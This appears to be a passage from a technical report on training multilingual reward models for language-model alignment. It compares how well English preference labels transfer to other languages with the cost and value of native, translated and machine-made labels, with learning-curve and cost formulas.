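W is the Wasserstein distance, and K caps how quickly the reward model's score can change with its input. Lowering either the English error or the distance lowers the limit. The proof assumes that one true standard of quality applies in both languages. If Korean speakers would reverse some English judgments, the method cannot detect this from unlabelled Korean text.

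The experiments used questions and answers from three Reddit forums, with 13,000 to 20,000 English training pairs from each, and machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. The base model was Gemma-2b, a small model that Google trained mainly on English.

| Training data | Pairwise accuracy, average of nine tests (%) |
| --- | --- |
| English labels | 62.0 |
| English labels, plus practice at predicting target-language text | 61.7 |
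| English labels and unlabelled target-language text (DIAL) | 66.1 |
| Translated labels in the target language | 65.9 |
| English labels and translated labels | 67.9 |

DIAL raised accuracy by about 4 points and matched training on translated labels. Simply training on text in the target language didn't help, so the gain seems to come from bringing the representations closer together. Unlabelled text may therefore partly replace the first labels a developer would buy in a language.

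Training on English labels alone did about 4 points worse here than training on translated ones, while Hong and colleagues found the reverse with their own translated data. A likely reason is that they used Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, which were trained on far more multilingual text than Gemma-2b and so gave English training more to build on.

The same reasoning suggests that DIAL would add less to a strong multilingual model, which may already represent languages similarly. The experiment was also easier than real use, because the unlabelled text was translated from posts on the same forums as the English labels, while ordinary Korean writing would differ in topic and style as well as language. Wu and Choudhury also warn that a model could align the two sets of representations without carrying over what matters for quality.

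### Good rankings without labels in the language

In a newer experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested whether Skywork, an English-trained reward model, is good enough to train other models. They translated 20,000 English prompts into six European languages and had two language models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, write 64 answers to each. Skywork scored the answers. For each prompt, the team paired the highest-scoring answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average, then trained the language models on these pairs with DPO.

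They reasoned that the reward model only has to rank answers correctly within each language, since constant differences in score between languages cancel out.

With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge, the trained EuroLLM beat the original in English and all six other languages, with win rates from 53.8% in Danish to 58.4% in Dutch. The trained aya-3B's win rates ranged from 55.5% to 66.3%. EuroLLM models trained in separate runs also beat the original in Galician, Irish, Maltese and Welsh, which have much less text online. The gains were smaller with a second judge, Magistral-Small, which rated the trained aya-3B slightly below the original in Danish and English. Magistral was also less accurate on M-RewardBench, scoring 78.9% against Qwen's 90.8%.

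These results show that a developer can improve a model in many languages without buying any labels in them. Native labels might still add something, since Zhang and colleagues didn't train a competing reward model on them. They also didn't directly measure how well the Skywork model ranked answers in each language. Its average scores differed by at most 0.9 points between languages, compared with a spread of about 6 within each, but a model could have equal averages and still rank Danish answers badly. Every language in the experiment was European and used the Latin alphabet.

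### Where transfer is weak

Transfer from English can fail completely. In *RELIC*, Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested two open reward models, one of them an earlier Skywork model, on four Indian languages with little text online: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. They translated three English preference datasets and had people check the translations. Pairwise accuracy averaged 52.7% over the 24 combinations of language, dataset and reward model, barely better than guessing. Scores ranged from 43.8% in Santali to 62.5% in Odia.

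One example is a request for help hotwiring a car. The Skywork model scored the safe answer above the unsafe one in English and Hindi. In Bodo, it scored the unsafe answer higher, at −2.45 compared with −3.64 for the safe one, so training on these scores would have rewarded the unsafe answer.

Ghosal and colleagues placed eight labelled examples from related languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, before each pair, and accuracy rose to between 58% and 78%. The reward models stayed the same, although the system for choosing the examples learned from labelled text in the target language. Hindi labels may therefore be useful to Bodo speakers, but Ghosal and colleagues didn't test whether English examples would have worked as well.

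Bodo is both distant from English and rare in base models' pretraining text, and these two causes are hard to separate. Korean and Chinese, where Hong and colleagues found gaps of 18 to 20 points for the English-trained Llama model, also differ from English more than Spanish and Italian do. Evidence from another task suggests that rarity matters more. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) tested how well models match images to captions in English and 13 other languages, and the amount of pretraining text predicted the gap better than similarity to English did. Wu and colleagues found no such relationship in their summarization experiments, but they were studying which languages are good to train on for transfer to others, and all six languages they used had plenty of text.

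Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems shows a similar pattern without any preference data. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), transfer was weaker for Swahili and Telugu, which gained more from training in the language itself. English often wasn't the best training language. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. A developer who wants one training language to serve many others should test a few candidates before settling on English.

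These findings suggest checking the base model before deciding what English labels can do. If a reward model trained on English scores 88% in a language, transfer already provides most of the accuracy needed. If it scores 52%, more English labels are unlikely to help, and a base model that knows the language better may help more than labels of any kind. Between these extremes, English data can serve as a starting point before buying a small number of labels in the target language. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) adapted models this way with only 100 target-language pairs.

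A better base model won't help where communities want different answers. English labels can teach a reward model that an answer should be accurate and clear, which probably holds everywhere, but they contain little information about how an Arab host expects a guest to behave. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected native speakers' ratings of answers to 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, covering topics such as social norms and proverbs. They trained language models on these ratings without a reward model. The native ratings improved answers to cultural questions more than general preference datasets did, even though those datasets, mostly translated from English, were 3 to 17 times as large.

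Some of that advantage must come from the subject matter, because the general data wasn't about culture. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of asking native speakers. Even on cultural questions, some learning transferred between communities. When Guo and colleagues mixed questions about foreign cultures into the training data, the average score on questions about Arab culture rose from 2.98 to 3.50 out of 10.

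## How accuracy rises with in-language labels

Transfer from English determines how accurate a reward model is in Swahili before it is trained on any Swahili labels. How much new labels improve accuracy depends on how many the model already has, since the first thousand usually help far more than the tenth thousand, and on whether a lack of labels is what limits accuracy. A learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of in-language labels, helps assess both factors.

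### Three parts of the curve

Let G(n) be the accuracy gap in a language after training on n in-language labels, with the data in all other languages held fixed. A convenient way to describe it is a power law with a floor:

G(n) = G_∞ + (G_0 − G_∞) × (1 + n/k)^(−β)

The starting gap, G_0, is the gap after transfer, with no in-language labels. The floor, G_∞, is the gap that would remain however many labels the developer bought. β controls how fast the gap shrinks, and k is the number of labels at which returns begin to fall noticeably. Transfer acts like already having k in-language labels. Buying k more doubles that total, and doubling it again takes another 2k.

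Suppose a language starts 10 points behind English, with a floor of 3 points, k = 1,000 and β = 0.5. The first 3,000 labels reduce the gap to 3 + 7 × 4^(−0.5) = 6.5 points. The next 12,000 reduce it only to 4.75. The marginal gain is the slope of the curve:

marginal gain = β × (G_0 − G_∞) / k × (1 + n/k)^(−β−1)

In this example it begins at 3.5 points per 1,000 labels and has fallen to 0.44 by the time the developer owns 3,000.

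More English data can improve the starting point, but only up to a limit. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) trained a small module on English labels to judge answers in several languages. Accuracy rose quickly in English and the other languages, then levelled off once about 20–30% of the English data was used. A full reward model has much more to learn than this module, so it may need a larger share of the data.

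### Swapping English items for Tamil ones

The clearest measurements of how accuracy rises with in-language labels come from Du and colleagues, who trained models on tasks such as identifying what a user wants and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Because these are classification-style tasks rather than comparisons between preference pairs, the results suggest the shape of the curve for a reward model but not how much accuracy a preference label would add.

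The team assembled 766,619 training items from public datasets and ran 81 training jobs. In the most relevant runs, each base model was trained on 24,000 items, either all in English or with 2,000 or 8,000 of them replaced by items in one other language. Because the total stayed the same, extra training can't explain the improvements. English accuracy also stayed stable, so a drop in English doesn't explain the smaller gap between languages.

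The table shows the results for Qwen3.8, with the gap in points and the average gain per 1,000 items calculated from it.

| Language | Gap with 0 items | Gap with 2,000 | Gap with 8,000 | Gain per 1,000, first 2,000 | Gain per 1,000, next 6,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 2.85 | 0.33 |
| Swahili | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 | 1.35 | 0.08 |
| Thai | 8.2 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 1.20 | −0.02 |
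| Vietnamese | 3.4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Malay | 2.6 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.15 | −0.20 |

Du and colleagues treat differences below 1.5 points as noise, and most of these figures come from a single run. At 2,000 items, the improvements in Tamil, Swahili, Thai and Malay are all larger than that, but half of the Malay improvement disappears at 8,000 items, so it may be partly luck. Accuracy in Vietnamese and Indonesian had little room to improve.

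On Gemma 4, no language's gap changed by more than 1 point. The Tamil gap rose from 4.6 points with no Tamil items to 5.4 with 8,000, and the Swahili gap fell from 6.5 to 6.0. A developer using this base model would have gained almost nothing overall from buying the labels, even in Swahili, where there was still a gap to close.

The results behind these averages varied by task. The pool had Tamil training items for only four of the test's 17 task types. On those four, 8,000 Tamil items raised Qwen3.8's accuracy by 12.5 points. On tasks with no training data in any language, Tamil accuracy stayed near 61% however many Tamil items the team added. Even Gemma 4 gained 5.1 points on the tasks with Thai training data. A developer who buys Tamil labels only for ordinary conversation should test safety and reasoning separately, because the improvement may not extend to them.

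### Which purchase comes next

If all items cost the same and all languages matter equally, the first 2,000 items for Qwen3.8 should go to Tamil, where accuracy rises by about 2.9 points per 1,000 items. The next 2,000 should go to Swahili or Thai, whose gains are too similar to rank. More Tamil items would raise accuracy less at that stage, even though Tamil would still have the largest gap.

If the gains add up when the languages are trained together, 2,000 items each in Tamil, Swahili and Thai would remove 10.8 points of gap in total, whereas 8,000 items in Tamil alone removed 7.7. Weighting the languages by importance can change the order, and Swahili would come first if its weight were more than about 2.1 times Tamil's.

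The first of the next 6,000 Tamil items would bring a larger gain than the average of 0.33, because the curve keeps flattening within that range. The power law can estimate the missing points, but it has four parameters and there are only three measurements, so many different curves fit. Each row below reproduces the Tamil results exactly.

| β | k | Floor (points) | Predicted gap at 20,000 items | Predicted gap at 100,000 items |
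| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,060 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 460 | 9.6 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| 0.25 | 212 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 9.5 |

The floor could be from 6.7 to 10.9 points, or outside that range with other values of β, but this uncertainty hardly affects a realistic purchase. All three curves predict a gap of about 11 points at 20,000 items and a marginal gain of 0.8 to 1.0 points per 1,000 items after the first 2,000. They also suggest that about half the benefit of those 2,000 came from the first 500, although no run tested so few. A developer who already has 2,000 labels can check this without buying more, by training on 500 and 1,000 of them.

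Accuracy would probably rise more slowly with preference labels than it did with these items, because annotators often disagree about which answer is better. If a share e of labels is wrong at random, each label carries at most (1 − 2e)² as much information as one from an error-free source. If 15% are wrong, that limit is 49%, so the same improvement would take at least twice as many labels.

### When the base model sets the limit

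Du and colleagues tried several ways to get past the point where the curve flattened. Training Qwen3.5 on a mixture of English and 13 other languages left a Tamil gap of 12.5 points. Four times as much data reduced the gap to 10.9 points, and twelve times as much reduced it to 9.6. Training all the model's weights, instead of the small set of added weights used in most runs, brought no improvement beyond noise. At high learning rates, it widened Qwen3.8's Tamil gap to as much as 33.6 points.

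Changing the base model reduced the gaps much more than adding in-language labels did. With the same number of English items and no Tamil ones, switching from Qwen3.8 to Gemma 4 cut the Tamil gap by 15 points, from 19.6 to 4.6. That is about twice the gain from 8,000 Tamil items. The switch also reduced the Swahili gap by 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 from 8,000 Swahili items, and did not lower English accuracy. Before any of this training, the original Gemma 4 already lost much less in Tamil than the original Qwen3.8 did, 3.9 points compared with 21.4.

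This makes pretraining the likely source of most of the gap. A base model pretrained on little Tamil may fail to understand the answers it has to compare, and a few thousand labels contain too little text to teach it the language. However, the floor can differ between models built on the same base. Two published decision models built on Qwen3.5 lose only 4.6 points in Tamil, far less than any of the team's own Qwen3.5 runs. Their developers haven't disclosed the training data, so the reason is unclear, but a better method may be able to reduce the gap below the floor seen in one set of experiments.

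Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern with real preference labels, although they trained language models directly and scored the models' answers. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.63 out of 10 on questions about Japanese culture, and training on native Japanese preferences raised its score to 3.11. Swallow, a version of the same model with extra training on Japanese text, scored 5.69 before preference training and 6.01 afterwards. Across three model families, the extra training on Japanese text added 1.1 to 3.1 points, while the preference labels added at most 0.5.

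Pretraining a model on a large Japanese corpus costs more than training on preference data, which covered only 757 Japanese questions, and few developers could afford it just to improve a reward model. But using a pretrained model that someone else has already released costs much less than a large annotation project, so it makes sense to compare the available base models before buying labels.

Guo and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that preference training needs a base model with some knowledge of the culture. On questions about Chinese culture, Mistral-7B started at 3.53 and gained only 0.08 points, which fits that conclusion. But Llama-3.1-8B started at 3.78 and gained 1.10, more than either of the stronger models they tested. A model with a low starting score has room to improve, but the score doesn't predict whether labels will improve it.

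### What English task data adds

A weak result in Tamil can also mean that the model hasn't learned the task in any language. In that case, English data may be enough. Du and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.8 by adding English training items for four tasks that the earlier training had left out. In a further set of runs, they also swapped in 2,000 Tamil items from other tasks. The total stayed at 24,000 items, and each figure in the table is an average of three runs.

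| Tamil accuracy (%) | Original English data | With English data for the four new tasks | With that and 2,000 Tamil items from other tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 55.7 | 84.3 | 81.7 |
| Deciding when to call a tool | 70.7 | 91.3 | 90.3 |
| Judging whether a passage is relevant | 93.7 | 67.0 | 72.0 |
| Detecting toxic text | 52.7 | 50.2 | 53.8 |
| Tasks covered by the Tamil items | 70.7 | 71.6 | 79.5 |

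English data raised Tamil accuracy by 28.6 points in mathematics and 20.6 in tool use, even though there were no Tamil examples of either task. Adding Tamil items brought no further gain on these two tasks, but raised accuracy by 7.9 points on the tasks they covered. A developer may therefore be able to teach a new skill in English and spend the Tamil budget on improving the use of Tamil.

English training made the model 26.7 points worse at judging relevance in Tamil, while its English accuracy changed by no more than 3 points. Testing only in English would have missed this loss, and the 2,000 Tamil items recovered little of it. For toxic text, English training didn't help in either language. A developer who adds English preference pairs for a new kind of prompt should check the effect on those prompts in every important language.

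Labels in other languages can provide part of the benefit of in-language labels. When Du and colleagues replaced half of the English items with items from 11 other languages, none of them Tamil or Swahili, Qwen3.8's Tamil gap fell from 19.6 to 16.6 points. Including Tamil and Swahili in the mixture reduced it to 14.4. The experiment doesn't show which of the 11 languages helped.

### What happens with preference pairs

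No published experiment appears to track a reward model's accuracy in a non-English language from zero native preference pairs to the number needed to match its accuracy in English. Each available study covers part of this range or measures something other than pairwise accuracy.

Wu and Choudhury come closest to measuring both ends of the accuracy curve, although their in-language labels were machine-translated. Their Reddit experiments compared English pairs alone with the same pairs plus translations into Korean, Thai or Chinese. In a separate experiment, they also trained and tested reward models on the original English posts, which gives a rough English benchmark. The table averages results across the three target languages.

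| Forum | Translated pairs added | Accuracy with English pairs only (%) | Accuracy with both (%) | Accuracy in English (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal advice | 20,000 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 77 |
| Science questions | 13,000 | 59.3 | 64.7 | 67 |
| Simple explanations | 20,000 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 74 |

On average, the translated labels cut the gap from 10.7 points to 4.8. The average gain was 0.45 points per 1,000 labels for legal advice, 0.41 for science and 0.17 for simple explanations. If the curve flattens as it did for decision models, the first few thousand labels produced larger gains than these averages and the last few thousand produced smaller ones.

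The remaining 4.8-point gap may not be the smallest achievable with native labels. The team translated both the training and the test pairs with NLLB 3.3B, the weaker translator in the M-RewardBench comparison, which may have erased the difference that made one answer better in some test pairs. The small, mainly English base model could also account for part of the gap. A current multilingual model would probably start closer to its English accuracy and gain less from each label.

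For Korean legal advice, Wu and Choudhury also varied the amount of data. Labelled Korean pairs at first gave better results than unlabelled Korean text did with the same method, but unlabelled text caught up as the amount grew. They think this was because the benefit of the labels levelled off. Their experiment comes closest to a full learning curve for a reward model, but it covers one forum and one language, with translated labels.

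Guo and colleagues trained six models on native preferences, using 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their Chinese cultural data. The full training set had 1,513 questions, each with one pair made from its best- and worst-rated answers, so a quarter of the set was fewer than 400 pairs. Even this amount could improve the models' answers, particularly those of the smaller models, and scores kept rising with more data. The result supports buying a few hundred native pairs as a first step. But it concerns cultural questions and models trained directly on preferences, so we can't infer from it how much a reward model's accuracy would rise.

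Lin and colleagues trained reward models on 100, 8,000 or 12,000, and 40,000 preference pairs in the target language. They mainly studied the effect of the starting point, comparing ordinary training with meta-learning, which uses several languages to prepare a model to adapt quickly to a new one. With 100 pairs, the meta-learned reward models were consistently more accurate. With the larger amounts, language models trained with the meta-learned rewards still did better in most languages. A good starting point may therefore still help after a developer has bought thousands of labels. The models were small, with 1.7 billion parameters in the 100-pair experiment and 270 million in one of the experiments with more data, so the advantage may be smaller in stronger base models.

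The widest range of dataset sizes comes from an experiment that didn't compare languages. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human annotators. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the results well for reward models of three sizes. But the formula predicts how much reward a developer can gain by using a reward model, not how often the model ranks a pair correctly. The study used 300 comparisons per prompt, so its smallest dataset had two prompts. A human annotation project would normally cover many more prompts with the same number of labels.

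Larger multilingual projects haven't measured how accuracy changes with the number of labels in each language. Wang and colleagues compared different subsets of their native data without varying the amount per language, and Hong and colleagues used 86,000 pairs in every language.

### Labelled examples in the prompt

For languages where an English-trained reward model does little better than chance, a developer can also put labelled examples in the prompt without retraining the model. Using eight examples, Ghosal and colleagues' method, RELIC, raised average accuracy in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia from 52.7% to 65.0%.

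The method needs more labels than the eight examples in each prompt, because the model that chooses those examples, the retriever, also has to be trained. Its training used 1,000 labelled items in the target language and 5,000 in each related language, such as Hindi or Bengali. The items came from the translated datasets, and each label marked a single answer as good or bad, so annotators wouldn't need to compare two answers.

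The examples had to be chosen carefully. On a set of safety questions, the Skywork reward model averaged 52.1% accuracy without examples and 50.8% with randomly chosen ones. A retriever trained only on the 1,000 target-language items raised accuracy to 64.3%, and adding the related languages raised it to 68.1%, so labels from the target language alone produced most of the improvement. In a separate test, accuracy rose steadily as the number of examples in the prompt increased from one to eight. The team did not try more because of limits on computing power and prompt length.

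Ghosal and colleagues didn't train the reward model on the same 1,000 items, so we can't tell which use of the labels would have been better. Putting examples in the prompt also makes every answer slower to score, which matters in reinforcement learning, where the reward model may score millions of answers. And 65% accuracy is still low, since the reward model ranks about one pair in three incorrectly.

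## The cost and value of native, translated and machine-made labels

A learning curve shows what the next 1,000 labels would add, but their cost depends on how they are made. With $1,000, a developer could buy 1,000 native labels at about $1 each or machine-translate tens of thousands of English pairs. The developer could also have a model judge answers in the target language. These machine-made labels cost little too, but they may be wrong more often or in different ways.

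### Prices and the supply of annotators

Published prices for a human label vary by a factor of 100. Lambert gives $1 to $10 per pair, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports $0.10 to $0.70 for its English preference data, which took annotators 10 seconds to 5 minutes per pair. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), native speakers received $125 to $200 for a simpler task, checking 200 pairs of sentences for meaning and naturalness, or $0.63 to $1.00 per pair.

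Job advertisements allow comparisons between languages, which these figures do not, but they show what workers earn rather than what a developer pays. Outlier, a platform linked to the data company Scale AI, offers pay in *Fluent in Tamil?* for ranking model answers, writing stories and checking facts. It advertises similar work in *Fluent in Malay?*, *Fluent in Mandarin Chinese?* and *Fluent in Dutch?*. The last column of the table assumes three minutes per judgment.

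| Language | Where the workers live | Maximum pay per hour | Pay per judgment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | India | $5.50 | $0.28 |
| Malay | Malaysia | $11 | $0.55 |
| Mandarin | US, Canada, UK | $20 | $1.00 |
| Dutch | Netherlands | $30 | $1.50 |

At these rates, $10,000 would cover the wages for about 36,000 Tamil judgments or 6,700 Dutch ones. The difference probably depends more on where the workers live than on the language. The Mandarin advertisement recruits only in three rich countries, and the Dutch one also asks for a background in science, writing or law. A developer would pay more than the wages, because the platform takes a share and someone has to check the work.

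Actual earnings can be much lower than the advertised maximum. Workers for Outlier told AlgorithmWatch, in *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, that their time in training and meetings is mostly unpaid. One language worker in Portugal estimated that they earned about $4 an hour when this time was included.

Money can't always buy labels quickly, because few projects have many annotators per language. Guo and colleagues recruited two native speakers to rate answers about Arab culture, and a third to check a sample of the ratings. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 annotators and labelled 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At a similar pace per person, three Swahili annotators would need about half a year to label 10,000 pairs.

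Machine-made labels have been much cheaper than human ones for years. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a label cost $0.06 from GPT-4 and $0.67 from a person. In *HRLAIF* (2024), ranking nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 and would have cost about ¥150 with three people labelling each pair. Both models are now obsolete, so these prices are only of historical interest.

### A formula for mixing translated and manual data

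Ahuja, Choudhury and Dandapat (2022), in *On the Economics of Multilingual Few-shot Learning*, borrowed a method from economics to decide how much of each kind of data to buy. A factory can make the same output with more machines or more workers, and a developer can reach the same accuracy with more translated data or more manual data. They modeled the score in a target language as

score = a_zs + a_t T^α_t + a_m M^α_m

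T is the number of machine-translated examples, and M is the number of examples that people created in the language. The first term, a_zs, is the score from English data alone. The coefficients a_t and a_m set how much each kind of data contributes. The exponents α_t and α_m lie between 0 and 1, so both kinds of data have diminishing returns.

If a translated example costs c_t and a manual one c_m, the total cost is c_t T + c_m M. The marginal gains are the slopes of the score:

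- one more translated example adds α_t a_t T^(α_t − 1)
- one more manual example adds α_m a_m M^(α_m − 1)

Suppose the last dollar spent on manual data added more than the last dollar spent on translation. Moving a dollar from translation to manual data would then raise the score at no extra cost. The cheapest combination is the one where no such move helps, which happens when the ratio of the marginal gains equals the ratio of the prices:

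α_m a_m M^(α_m − 1) / (α_t a_t T^(α_t − 1)) = c_m / c_t

Solving for M gives the best amount of manual data for any amount of translated data:

M = (c_t α_m a_m / (c_m α_t a_t))^(1 / (1 − α_m)) × T^((1 − α_t) / (1 − α_m))

Ahuja and colleagues fitted the formula to a question-answering task, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They trained mBERT, a multilingual model with 178 million parameters, on 3,080 combinations of English, translated and manual data in eight languages. They measured performance with F1, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 100. The table applies their published parameters to two possible purchases, starting from a model already trained on all 3,696 English examples.

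| Language | Points from translating all 3,696 examples | Points from 1,000 manual examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telugu | 0.0 | 34 |
| Bengali | 0.2 | 18 |
| Swahili | 1.6 | 14 |
| Finnish | 1.8 | 10 |
| Arabic | 0.4 | 9 |
| Korean | 0.0 | 9 |
| Indonesian | 0.0 | 9 |
| Russian | 0.0 | 8 |

Manual data was useful enough to be worth buying at a much higher price than translated data. For Swahili, Ahuja and colleagues calculated that a developer should buy about 3.2 manual examples for every translated one, even if each manual example cost ten times as much. If it cost 100 times as much, the developer should buy only about 8 manual examples for every 100 translated ones.

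These ratios come from a simplified formula that treats the two exponents as equal. With the published Swahili values (0.37 for manual data and 0.42 for translated), the full formula gives ratios of roughly 1.5 and 0.04 at 1,000 translated examples. The direction is the same, and most of the money still goes to manual data. When a manual example costs 100 times as much as a translated one, a ratio of 0.04 means spending $4 on manual examples for every $1 on translation.

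These ratios are imprecise because the formula's predictions were typically off by 5.8 points for combinations left out of the fit, while translation never added even 2 points in the table. Ahuja and colleagues also concluded that the best plan always includes some manual data, provided translation isn't free. This follows from their formula, in which the slope of M^α_m is infinite at zero, so the first manual example is worth any price. On a curve with a finite slope at zero, like the one used earlier for learning curves, buying only cheap translation could be the best plan.

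Translation was more useful when English data was scarce. When the model had only 2,000 English examples, translating them all into Telugu added about 1.6 points, whereas translation added nothing when it had 3,696. The supply of English examples also limits how much a developer can translate. In the Swahili plan with manual data at 100 times the price, the English examples ran out once the score passed about 70, and further improvement required manual data. A developer of reward models is less likely to reach this limit because hundreds of thousands of English preference pairs exist.

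The derivation still applies to preference labels, but the parameter values don't, because mBERT is tiny by today's standards and machine translation has improved. Translation is also harder to use for question answering, because the team had to locate each answer again in the translated passage. Preference pairs don't need that step, and translated pairs raised accuracy by 3 to 9 points in Wu and Choudhury's Reddit experiments.

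### Native and translated preference data

Developers still rely heavily on translation. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which presents a family of Hebrew models, used an in-house model to translate 150,000 English preference pairs. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) used a version of GPT-5 to translate 3,000 pairs into Chinese, Indonesian, Korean, Swahili and Bengali. Nobody appears to have fitted Ahuja and colleagues' formula to native and translated preference labels, so the best price ratio for them is unknown.

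Guo and colleagues' experiments on cultural questions are the closest recent comparison. Their full results also include native labels on general topics, from the HelpSteer3 dataset, which help separate the effect of native labels from the effect of topic. The table averages the scores of four models, each tested on 150 questions per culture.

| Training data | Chinese culture (1–10) | Arab culture (1–10) |
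| --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | 5.27 | 3.84 |
| General topics, translated (OpenOrca) | 5.11 | 3.99 |
| General topics, translated (UltraFeedback) | 5.35 | 4.18 |
| General topics, native (HelpSteer3) | 5.03 | not tested |
| Cultural topics, native | 5.75 | 4.29 |

The Chinese datasets were similar in size, with 1,100 to 2,000 pairs each. Native labels on general topics did worse than both translated datasets, which suggests that the choice of questions mattered more than who judged the answers. In Arabic, 2,000 translated UltraFeedback pairs produced three-quarters of the improvement that 644 native questions did, even though the test was about Arab culture. The evidence is limited because the datasets also differ in answer quality, and nobody collected translated labels on the same cultural questions.

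It therefore makes sense to use native annotators where local knowledge matters, and cheaper labels for prompts on subjects such as mathematics or general science. A developer who pays Arabic speakers to judge explanations of photosynthesis may learn little that they couldn't have learned from English labels.

Some useful preference pairs need no new judgment. The Dicta-LM team noticed that after a web search returned text in another language, the model would continue in that language instead of the user's. They created pairs in which the rejected answer had this fault, so they knew the label in advance. *CAPO* (2025) reused human corrections of machine translations, with the corrected text as preferred and the raw translation as rejected. It needed only 100 pairs for each translation direction. Such pairs can teach a model to prefer fluent text, but not which of two fluent answers is more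 helpful.

### Letting an English-trained model label other languages

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, produced labels without annotators or a separate reward model. They started from a Llama 3 model that had already gone through DPO on English preferences. DPO makes preferred answers more likely, so comparing the model before and after training reveals what it learned to prefer:

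r(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability before DPO, and β is a constant. If training doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of another, the first answer's score is β log 4 higher than the second's.

This score is most reliable for English prompts, since all the preference training was in English. To judge a Spanish answer, Yang and colleagues therefore paired it with the English version of the prompt, x_en, plus an instruction to reply in Spanish. They also subtracted a penalty for length:

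R(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y | x_en) / π_ref(y | x_en)] − α|y|

where |y| is the length of the answer and α sets the size of the penalty. The model wrote ten answers to each of 3,000 prompts in every language. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, and the team trained the model on these pairs with DPO. They then repeated the process with the improved model.

GPT-4o judged 100 pairs in each language to check the labels. The table gives the share of labels that matched its judgments, alongside three alternatives.

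| Agreement with GPT-4o (%) | English | Spanish | Russian | German | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English prompt, original answer | 71 | 61 | 62 | 67 | 69 |
| Original prompt and answer | 71 | 56 | 57 | 54 | 57 |
| English prompt, answer translated into English | 71 | 46 | 47 | 46 | 48 |
| Reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 65 | 62 | 61 | 62 | 63 |

Using the English prompt raised agreement outside English from 56% to about 65% on average. Translating the answers into English reduced it to about chance, probably because the small translation model distorted them. The lead over the reward model trained on multilingual human votes is less than 3 points outside English, too small to be sure of with so few pairs.

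GPT-4o makes mistakes too, so the labels' 65% agreement with it isn't the same as 65% accuracy. If GPT-4o were right 80% of the time and its mistakes were unrelated to those in the labels, the labels would be right 75% of the time. If both tended to make the same mistakes, such as overrating confident answers, the labels' accuracy could be lower than 65%. Only native speakers could settle how accurate the labels are, and the study had none check them.

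Despite the errors, training on the labels improved the model. Its average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 13.7% to 26.4% after two rounds. Part of the increase came from longer answers; after correcting for length, the win rate rose from 12.3% to 18.2%. In a separate experiment with languages that have less text online, the uncorrected win rate rose from 14.2% to 29.6% in Thai and from 4.4% to 14.1% in Bengali, but only from 3.4% to 6.3% in Swahili. The method can only choose among answers the model produces, so it works only if the model can already write some good answers in the language.

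Machine-made labels look like excellent value if their errors are random. At the 2023 prices of $0.06 per machine-made label and $0.67 per human label, $1,000 buys about 16,700 machine-made labels or 1,500 human ones. By the earlier limit, a label with error rate e is worth at most (1 − 2e)² of a perfect label. If the machine is right 65% of the time and people are right 75% of the time, the machine-made labels are worth up to 1,500 perfect labels and the human ones about 370.

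But many errors in machine-made labels are systematic. A model trained on English preferences will apply them to Swahili, including any that Swahili speakers don't share. If it can't detect stilted Swahili, it will miss that fault in every pair. It will also pass on any preference for long answers that the length penalty doesn't remove. A reward model can average out random errors over many pairs, but it will learn a consistent error as if it were a real preference, and more labels will reinforce the error. Translated labels carry over English preferences in the same way.

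More cheap data doesn't reliably help, even in English. The Skywork team added 12 million unfiltered preference pairs to its starting data and saw almost no improvement. Accuracy rose steadily when the team instead had people verify fewer than 500,000 pairs and used them to guide the automatic filtering of tens of millions more. A much smaller project could similarly have native speakers check a few hundred machine-made labels in each language before training on them. If the mistakes cluster in one kind of prompt, money for native labels is best spent on that kind. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) similarly sends selected pairs to people and has a model label the rest.

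### Several annotators per pair, or more pairs

Human labels are often wrong too, and a common remedy is to ask several people about each pair, as HelpSteer3 did with three to five annotators. If each annotator is right with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

For q = 0.75, this is 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84. But the same three judgments could have labelled three different pairs. The table compares two ways of allocating 3,000 judgments, using the (1 − 2e)² limit.

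| Use of 3,000 judgments | Correct labels (%) | Worth in perfect labels, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3,000 pairs, one annotator each | 75 | 750 |
| 1,000 pairs, majority of three | 84 | 473 |

Labelling more pairs is clearly better than collecting three labels per pair and taking a majority vote, even though a quarter of the labels are wrong. This is partly because a majority vote discards information, since it gives the same label whether the annotators were unanimous or split two to one.

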